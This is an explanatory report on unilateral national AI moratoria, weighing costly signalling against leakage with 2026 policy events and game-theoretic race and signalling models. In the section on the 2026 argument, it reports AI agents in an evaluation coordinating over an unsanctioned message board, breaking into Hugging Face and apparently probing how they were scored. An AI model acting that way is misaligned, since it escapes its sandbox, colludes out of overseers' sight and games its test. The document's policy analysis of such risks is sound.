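# Unilateral national AI moratoria: a credible signal of restraint, or leakage to rival states?

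## What would a national AI moratorium stop, and who wants one?

A unilateral national AI moratorium is a halt to frontier training that one state imposes on the developers under its jurisdiction, without a matching commitment from any other state. Frontier training means training AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. It takes large amounts of compute, which includes the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. The strongest models in 2026 come from American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind, so the debate is mostly about whether the United States should stop first. No country has imposed such a moratorium. Supporters think one could persuade a rival to stop as well, while critics think it would let the rival take the lead.

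### What stops and what keeps running

A pause on training new AI models need not stop people from running existing ones. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the pause supporter argues that the chatbots people already use would go on working in both countries. The moratorium's other effects depend largely on what the government chooses to forbid.

The simplest moratorium would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Work below that threshold would continue, including most academic work and most commercial products. Lawmakers already use such thresholds for milder purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Developers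 keep learning to get more out of the same amount of it, so models trained under a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. The version that dominated the autumn's debate comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes writing this into law, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

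A conditional pause halts the same training as an ordinary one but ends, under an announced rule, if rivals do not match it within a set time. People disagree about whether a pause with such an exit would be believed. The term can be confusing because some campaigners use it for a pause that begins only once the other parties have agreed, so that no country has to pause first.

A ban on new data centres works more slowly. Developers can keep training models on existing chips, so the ban constrains them only as they outgrow those chips. It also limits the running of models, which uses the same buildings. American states have moved some way in this direction for reasons that have little to do with rogue AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) describes state lawmakers introducing restrictions at a record pace as communities object to electricity costs, water use and noise.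 Pennsylvania now requires developers who want state permits to first make binding commitments on energy affordability and secure local approval. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a bilateral limit, under which Washington and Beijing would cap the gigawatts of new capacity each may build, on the theory that recursive self-improvement needs enormous additions of hardware.

The US government has already restrained its own companies in a narrower way, by restricting what they release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. This restraint was one-sided but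 modest, because the companies lost sales but could continue training models.

### A company's pause, a country's pause and a mutual one

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended the pause on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI paused to make repairs and decided for itself when to stop and restart, while its competitors remained free to train. The episode still shows that a leading developer can shut down its largest jobs and restart them within a fortnight, so a government-ordered halt would be technically possible.

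A single AI company that paused voluntarily would not make the world safer, according to Fudan University's account of a report by Anthropic, itself an AI developer. The company would fall behind technically and commercially while its competitors advanced. Anthropic therefore had in mind a pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, with verification, meaning that each party can check that the others have stopped.

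A national moratorium solves the domestic part of that problem, because all the country's developers stop at once and none loses customers to another. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination between companies as "legally challenging" without government support, and a moratorium also avoids that obstacle. But developers abroad can continue, so the argument against one laboratory stopping alone also applies to one country stopping alone.

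Competitive pressure may be weaker between countries than between American laboratories. The laboratories are close competitors, and a customer can switch between them in an afternoon. The gap between the country with the most capable AI and the country behind it may be wider, and the second country may owe part of its progress to the first country's work. The case for or against a national halt depends far more on the size of that gap and the extent of that reliance than on the general observation that racing is hard to stop.

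### Signal or leakage

The case for pausing first is that it could break a deadlock. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says that America cannot pause because China will not. An official in Beijing could say the same about America, and neither government could disprove the other's claim by talking, because one that planned to race would also say it was willing to stop. Halting its own best laboratories would be stronger evidence, because the country would lose money and some of its lead, and a state bent on dominance would not accept those losses. This makes the halt a costly signal, an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not take it. A rival that believes the signal has less to fear from stopping too. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by the Center for American Progress, makes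 a milder version of this argument. She says a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it.

Critics point out that dangerous AI is dangerous wherever it is trained. A national halt stops training in one country but doesn't reduce demand for it, so money, researchers and customers move to where training is still legal. This is leakage, an increase in an activity abroad caused by restricting it at home. Meanwhile, rivals that were behind catch up, and the most capable models start to come from developers whom the pausing state can neither inspect nor sue. The pausing state also gets nothing in return for a concession it might have traded for a treaty. At an event on 8 September, Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*.

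Both claims could be true together. Beijing might believe the halt completely and take advantage of it anyway.

### Hardly anyone asks for it

In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly proposes a negotiated, mutually enforceable pause, and an opponent keeps replying that pausing unilaterally would be suicide. The dialogue is a joke, and Alexander plainly sides with the supporter, but the positions it quotes are real. PauseAI, which Alexander calls the biggest activist group in the area, writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to say they are willing to halt that no country is disadvantaged by agreeing. David Krueger, keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, describes a sequence that starts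 with company leaders, moves to the United States and China, and then extends to everyone else. He points out that it doesn't include an American pause on its own. The supporter ends by challenging the opponent to name one person who wants a unilateral pause.

*America First*, an essay prompted by the summer's open letter on pacing, comes closest to proposing a national moratorium, though its proposal is tentative. It starts from a tension in what American AI leaders say. They warn that China will overtake the United States, but they also complain that Chinese laboratories progress by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the complaint is right, slowing American models would also slow Chinese ones, without a treaty. This case for acting alone does not depend on persuading Beijing through a signal of restraint.

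*America First* acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It relies on some posts on X and one independent researcher's rough estimate of how much Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, owes to American models, and it grants that Chinese teams have invented techniques that American laboratories now use. A more serious problem is that its proposed slowdown would not restrict automated research inside the laboratories, which is what frightens most of the people calling for a slowdown. Companies would slow what they make public while internal work continued at closer to full speed, which would protect the American lead.

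Amodei takes a position in between. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Yet the legislation he outlined in November would limit the speed of AI development, and it would bind companies in the United States. He pairs the idea with talks with China and continued export controls on chips, but the law itself would be a national first step. That makes unilateral pacing a more realistic prospect in American politics than a unilateral moratorium. The Center for American Progress defends a different unilateral step, in which the United States might publish its research on aligning and controlling AI even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models are good for Americans too.

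### The argument in 2026

This year's debate grew out of an accident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents of its own. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

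On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. They asked Washington only to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in case the world came to need them, and did not specify the tools. The letter did not quite call for a slowdown, though later press coverage tended to describe it that way.

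Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, before Amodei had published his essay. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a pause. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much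 from studying them, but argued that an extra year or two would now be useful. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic committed to immediately and unilaterally; common limits among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Competitors agreed within hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk of xAI saying "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google's parent Alphabet also agreed, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). All three endorsed a coordinated slowdown, but none offered to stop alone.

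President Trump answered the next day from a golf tournament in Ireland. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026), and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the alarm. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge over China would be a national security threat. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

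That last argument is odd, because a country risks least by slowing down when it has a long lead. Bessent also objects to a pause that no other country matches, whereas the industry leaders had asked for a coordinated one. His concern still has some basis, because if Congress passed a pacing law before any deal with Beijing, the law would restrain Americans first.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

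The United States has so far relied on self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but sets no limit on training. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive in mid-September and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

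Trump and Xi agreed in September that the United States and China would set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

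Britain has called for human control of AI without proposing a halt. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always remain in charge of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

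## When would stopping alone be in a country's own interest?

Stopping alone can serve a country's own interest if its rival would then prefer to stop too, or if the country is far enough ahead to slow down and still finish first. Both conditions depend on how each government ranks a few possible outcomes. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out which rankings would make a unilateral moratorium sensible, but not to find out which rankings Washington or Beijing actually holds.

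### Four outcomes and two games

Suppose two countries each choose between pausing frontier training and racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns illustrative values to the four possible outcomes. Both countries face the same payoffs, so each number below is the value to whichever country chooses the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
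| **Country races** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split control equally unless only one races, in which case it takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. Racing deducts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing deducts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while racing alone is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the example is useful for its logic and not as an estimate.

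If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival races, the country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma where both race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

Suppose an unanswered advance were worth only 2. A country would still do best to race if its rival raced, but it would do best to pause if its rival paused. Game theorists call this a trust game, a stag hunt or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both countries pausing or both racing. In each, neither country can do better by changing course alone. Scott Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is consistent with either game, because it shows only how he would respond if China raced. The games differ only in how a country would respond if its rival paused.

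Whether a country gains by stopping first depends largely on whether it and its rival are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. A moratorium is public, so the rival sees it before choosing whether to stop. In a trust game, the rival then does best by stopping too, so a country that foresees this can safely stop first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best by racing on unless something else makes racing unattractive, such as sanctions or monitoring backed by a threat to restart.

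### The break-even chance

Suppose the leading country is sure that its rival will race if it does, and values that outcome at 1.0. Pausing first is worth 2.5 to the leading country if the rival follows and 0.6 if the rival doesn't. Pausing first therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the rival follows is greater than (1.0 − 0.6) / (2.5 − 0.6), or about 21%.

The required chance of reciprocity, one in five, is low partly because a mutual race is already nearly as bad as being left behind, so the leader has little to lose by stopping. It is also low because the calculation assumes that the rival will always race if the leader does. If there were a 10% chance that the rival would stop even while the leader raced, racing would be worth 1.22, and the required chance of reciprocity would rise to about 33%.

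However, once the leader has stopped, a rival with the values in the table earns 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by following, so it will race. A leader that knew this would put the chance of reciprocity at zero and would expect to lose 0.4 by pausing first. The 21% is therefore best read as the chance that the rival's preferences differ from those in the table, perhaps because it fears catastrophe more or cares less about control.

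Modest changes to Gan's numbers, which nobody has measured, can change which game the countries are playing. In Gan's calculation, an unanswered advance becomes worth less than a mutual pause once the chance of catastrophe from a single racing country exceeds 34%, rather than the assumed 20%. The leader then needs a higher chance of reciprocity, about 26%, to justify pausing, because a lone racer also endangers the country that waits. But the rival now has a selfish reason to follow. If control were worth less than 2, rather than the assumed 4, a country would do better to pause whatever its rival did.

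### How bad would losing control have to be?

Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, matches capable people across most such tasks. Hunter Ash, who also defends racing, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, while building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash thinks deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

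*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and disputes that figure. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one country builds it alone, that country either wins or loses control of it, which would mean doom. Building alone is a bad bet, and the race is a trust game, once the probability of doom exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%.

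The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect this crossover, because a country can lose only if the rival builds. It does affect how sure a country must be that its rival won't build before it stops. A reader of the essay objected that a leader who hoped superintelligence would save them from dying of old age might value winning almost without limit. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension.

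*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a slightly different calculation to locate the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. The country that develops AGI first gets a large reward and the other a smaller one. If either accelerates at the expense of safety, both bear a cost. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first above 50%, and its expected gain is that increase multiplied by the difference between the two rewards. With rewards of 10 and 2 and an increase of 20 percentage points, the gain is 1.6. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the cost to each country is below 1.6, and a coordination game if it is higher. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, extends a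 race model to include cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

Countries face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game. A country that thinks it is about to reach AGI first has little to fear from later punishment, so the threat works best when AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

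In both the RAND model and the essay's model, a country has no reason to hold back if its rival will race regardless. In the RAND model, the full shared harm occurs as soon as anyone accelerates. In the essay's model, only the first superintelligence matters. Since a second racer adds no danger in either model, a country that stops alone gives up its chance of winning and is no safer. According to an author comment on the essay, this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, and at high enough risk, pausing would be the only stable choice. I would give more weight to whether the loser's AI could cause a disaster than to any of the payoffs.

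### Is winning worth having?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe. That advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. If the rival could steal the work instead, there would be no lead. Gaining such an advantage quickly also implies that capabilities would grow too fast for anyone to develop reliable controls. And whoever controlled the system would dominate their own country as well as foreign ones.

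Their illustrative payoffs for a country are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a country choosing at the same time as its rival should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore think that even far from perfect verification could be good enough. But the one-in-nine threshold depends on the payoff of 10, which is no better measured than Gan's 2.5.

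Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a self-interested state would race. The United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control, but also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, with results just as bad for America, so it builds. In this example, an American halt would make sense only if it influenced China enough to bring that 20% chance below 10%.

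In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves step by step, a country that is one step ahead may not be able to dominate its rivals, and might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals can prevent such a gap by stealing models, distilling them or sabotaging data centres. Explosive progress might produce the gap, but it would also raise the risk that nobody could control the AI.

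They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers of racing, and the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races, so it is never the worse choice. If the leader stopped, a rival would be indifferent between stopping too and racing on, and any extra danger in racing alone would tip it towards stopping.

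These two arguments against racing differ on how much a country risks by stopping alone. Katzke and Futerman's argument needs a decisive advantage to make the race so dangerous, but that same advantage would make being left behind a disaster. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, the stakes are lower, so a country that stopped first and misjudged its rival would lose less.

### A leader that can afford to slow down

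So far the two countries have been equals, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can differ in capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it is indifferent to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

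When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the lead, so the leader takes as much care as it can without making that cut worthwhile. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60%. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

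More information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In a model with two fully hostile teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and 67% if everyone knows them all. This counts against the idea that openness will calm a race. But it applies less directly to verification, which is mainly about checking who has stopped rather than who is ahead.

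Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on this model and remove one of its restrictions, that a disaster can never be worse than losing to a hated rival. Their version has four main variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
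- The cost of catastrophe is measured against a safe win, so a cost of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty reflects doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. More of it makes the race more like a lottery.

Each country either races or pauses. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. If a pausing country wins, there is no such risk. Each country has two thresholds for how harmful a catastrophe would be. Above its cooperation threshold, it will pause if its rival pauses. Above its unilateral-break threshold, it will pause even if its rival races.

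The thresholds produce four possible worlds. In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, they may settle on a mutual pause or a mutual race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show the cost of catastrophe at which each world appears in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty.

| Leader's advantage | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
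|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With an advantage of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of races in which both countries make the same choice. A cost of catastrophe of 2 puts the countries in Subversion. If the follower races, the leader's expected payoff is 0.45 from racing and 0.51 from pausing, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the follower's expected payoff is 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. Pausing is therefore rational for the leader even though the follower doesn't join it, and it still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%. Above a cost of 3.6, the follower responds to the leader's pause by pausing too, as supporters of a moratorium hope.

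### Pausing without giving up the race

In the Subversion example, "pausing" is much closer to pacing than to a halt in frontier training, because the paused leader takes a slower, perfectly safe route and still has a 62% chance of building superintelligence first. If a paused country had no chance of winning, the same formulas would make pausing against a racing rival a mistake, however bad a catastrophe would be. The rival's 15% risk would apply whether or not the leader raced, so the leader would give up its own chance of winning without avoiding that risk. The model therefore supports pacing by a country with a comfortable lead. It could also support a short halt that ended before the follower caught up, but it gives little support for an open-ended halt.

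The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of respondents in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. The same number determines how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. At a 5% risk, the harm from catastrophe needed to sustain a mutual pause between equals rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Either reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 or doubling the technological uncertainty lowers it to 0.8. The model also assumes that countries choose only once and that the race ends with the first superintelligence.

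Researchers also disagree about whether a close race favours restraint. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that parity was a reason to stop racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to call the race off. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, say that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the countries are nearly level.

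The table largely reconciles them. Two equally advanced countries can sustain a mutual pause once the cost of catastrophe reaches 1.6, a lower threshold than when one leads by 0.1 or 0.2. But neither will pause while the other races until the cost reaches 8.9, so parity favors negotiating a mutual pause over stopping alone.

In all these models, the deciding factor is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, and cite a 2023 open letter for a pause with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These examples show growing concern among researchers and the American public, but they are much weaker evidence of how either government would weigh catastrophe against losing the race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same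 model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they recommend both unilateral and cooperative American efforts on safety. If they are right, the break-even calculation is wrong to assume that both countries are currently racing. In a trust game, that gives America a strong reason for restraint, since racing could provoke China into racing too. With Gan's payoffs, however, it tempts America to press on, because an unanswered advance is worth 3.2.

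## What makes a pause a believable signal?

Before matching an American pause, China would want to know whether the United States had stopped out of restraint or only to get China to stop. A promise can't settle that question, because a government that planned to restart as soon as its rival slowed down would make the same promise. The pause itself is better evidence, but only if it hurts an insincere government more than a sincere one, since otherwise both would be equally willing to pause.

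### Cheap enough to make, too dear to fake

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates Kydd's model with payoffs that the table below applies to pausing and racing. A restrained state has the preferences of the trust game and likes a mutual pause best. An exploitative state has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and would rather race while its rival pauses. Each state knows its own kind but not its rival's.

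| | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrained state** | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Exploitative state** | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Being left behind is equally bad for restrained and exploitative states. But an exploitative state that pauses also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, which a restrained state doesn't want anyway.

The states choose twice, first in a trial round and then in the main round. Suppose each sees a 25% chance that the other is restrained, and the stakes in the trial are 0.8 times those in the main round. A restrained state that pauses in the trial can expect 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8, or −0.2, from that round. The pause also wins the trust of a restrained rival, which adds a 25% chance of a mutual pause worth 2 in the main round. The total is 0.3, compared with 0.2 from racing. An exploitative state can expect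 0.4 from racing in the trial, but only 0.1 from pausing to win its rival's trust and betraying it later. Only the restrained state does better by pausing, so its rival can take the pause as a sign of restraint.

The result depends on the size of the trial, as the same calculation shows for smaller and larger ones.

| Stakes of the trial | Restrained state: pause or race | Exploitative state: pause or race | Who pauses |
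|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 or 0.05 | 0.40 or 0.10 | Both, so the pause proves nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.30 or 0.20 | 0.10 or 0.40 | Only the restrained state |
| 1.6 | 0.10 or 0.40 | −0.30 or 0.80 | Neither |

With 25% trust, any trial between 0.5 and 1.0 separates the two kinds of state, but with 10% trust, the range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. In a later book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd wrote that restrained states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". That is true in this example because the range never quite disappears. But a government that deeply distrusts its rival would have to choose a trial within a very narrow range, without being able to measure either the stakes or the trust.

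Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Medium-sized trials worked best, as Kydd had predicted. Restrained players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a restrained partner, pairs of restrained players still failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at most medium stakes. The players knew the exact payoffs and odds, which governments never do, so the model is probably too optimistic about governments as well.

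A unilateral moratorium faces a more basic problem, because in Kydd's model both states move at once. An exploitative state that pauses in the trial gives up the chance to exploit a rival that may also be pausing. If the rival is certain to race through the trial, that chance does not exist. Both kinds of leader then lose 0.8 by pausing and hope to gain 2 from a reassured rival afterwards, so pausing cannot distinguish them, whatever the size of the trial. A leader that stops alone needs to give up something that an exploitative state would miss more than a non-exploitative one would.

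### The costs of a moratorium

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, by creating a penalty they suffer only if they break their word, or they can sink costs, by taking on a cost at the start that they can't recover. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender can recoup them, like a deposit, by doing what it said it would.

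A moratorium combines several of these.

| Part of the moratorium | Kind of cost | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | Tied hands | Leaders who repeal it may pay a political price |
| Idle data centres | Installment | Owners keep paying for buildings and for chips that lose value |
| Forgone revenue | Sunk once lost, installment while the pause lasts | Companies can't recover the missed sales |
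| A shrinking lead | Sunk once lost, installment while the pause lasts | The state also has less to gain by restarting |
| Chips that can be switched back on | None | The state can stop paying whenever it likes |

The losses companies take by leaving data centres idle can signal restraint, but the money they have already spent on them can't, because they spent it in order to race. The losses may be modest if the owners can use the same chips to run existing models. An ordinary moratorium also has no reducible cost, meaning one that the government pays up front and can recover by keeping its promise. The government would have to add one, for example by depositing something valuable that it would forfeit if it restarted early.

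Most of a moratorium's costs lie in the future, and the government can avoid them by ending the pause. Quek notes that such installment costs may need to be backed by tied hands, meaning constraints that make it hard to back out. The credibility of idle data centres therefore depends on how hard it is to reverse the law that keeps them idle, and a law that a president could waive would add little credibility.

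Small sacrifices may not help much either. Quek asked 1,707 American adults whether a country would carry out a threat to go to war, and varied the cost of the threat on a scale from 0 to 10. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable at a cost of 10 but not at 2. Reducible costs helped even at 2. The respondents judged an imaginary country's threats, and a promise of restraint may work differently. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a few weeks of lost sales would make a pause more believable.

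*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four costs to AI policy. It classes public commitments as tied hands, licensing requirements as sunk costs, and tools that account for chip use in data centres as installment costs. A moratorium that included licensing and chip accounting would carry costs beyond the lost training, and the chip accounting would also give a rival something to check.

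### How much would a pretender pay?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the four costs to study a different promise. They imagine that the United States keeps building AI until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against any other country indefinitely. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use this power to threaten their survival. They deliberately leave aside the option of not building such powerful AI.

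They identify two problems that ordinary signalling theory tends to miss. The power-shift problem is that the penalty for breaking a promise has to still matter to America after AI has made it more powerful. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state that powerful AI had made rich, and a state that no longer needed other countries might not care what they thought of it. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who stay may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

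In Patell and Guest's model, the rival sees America's signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't attack, America gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The model uses only symbols, but numbers make the logic easier to follow. Suppose war would leave each side 3 units worse off, and dominance would be worth 10 units to an aggressive America but nothing extra to a restrained one. A restrained America would give up as much as 3 units to prevent the war. An aggressive America would give up as much as 13, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance.

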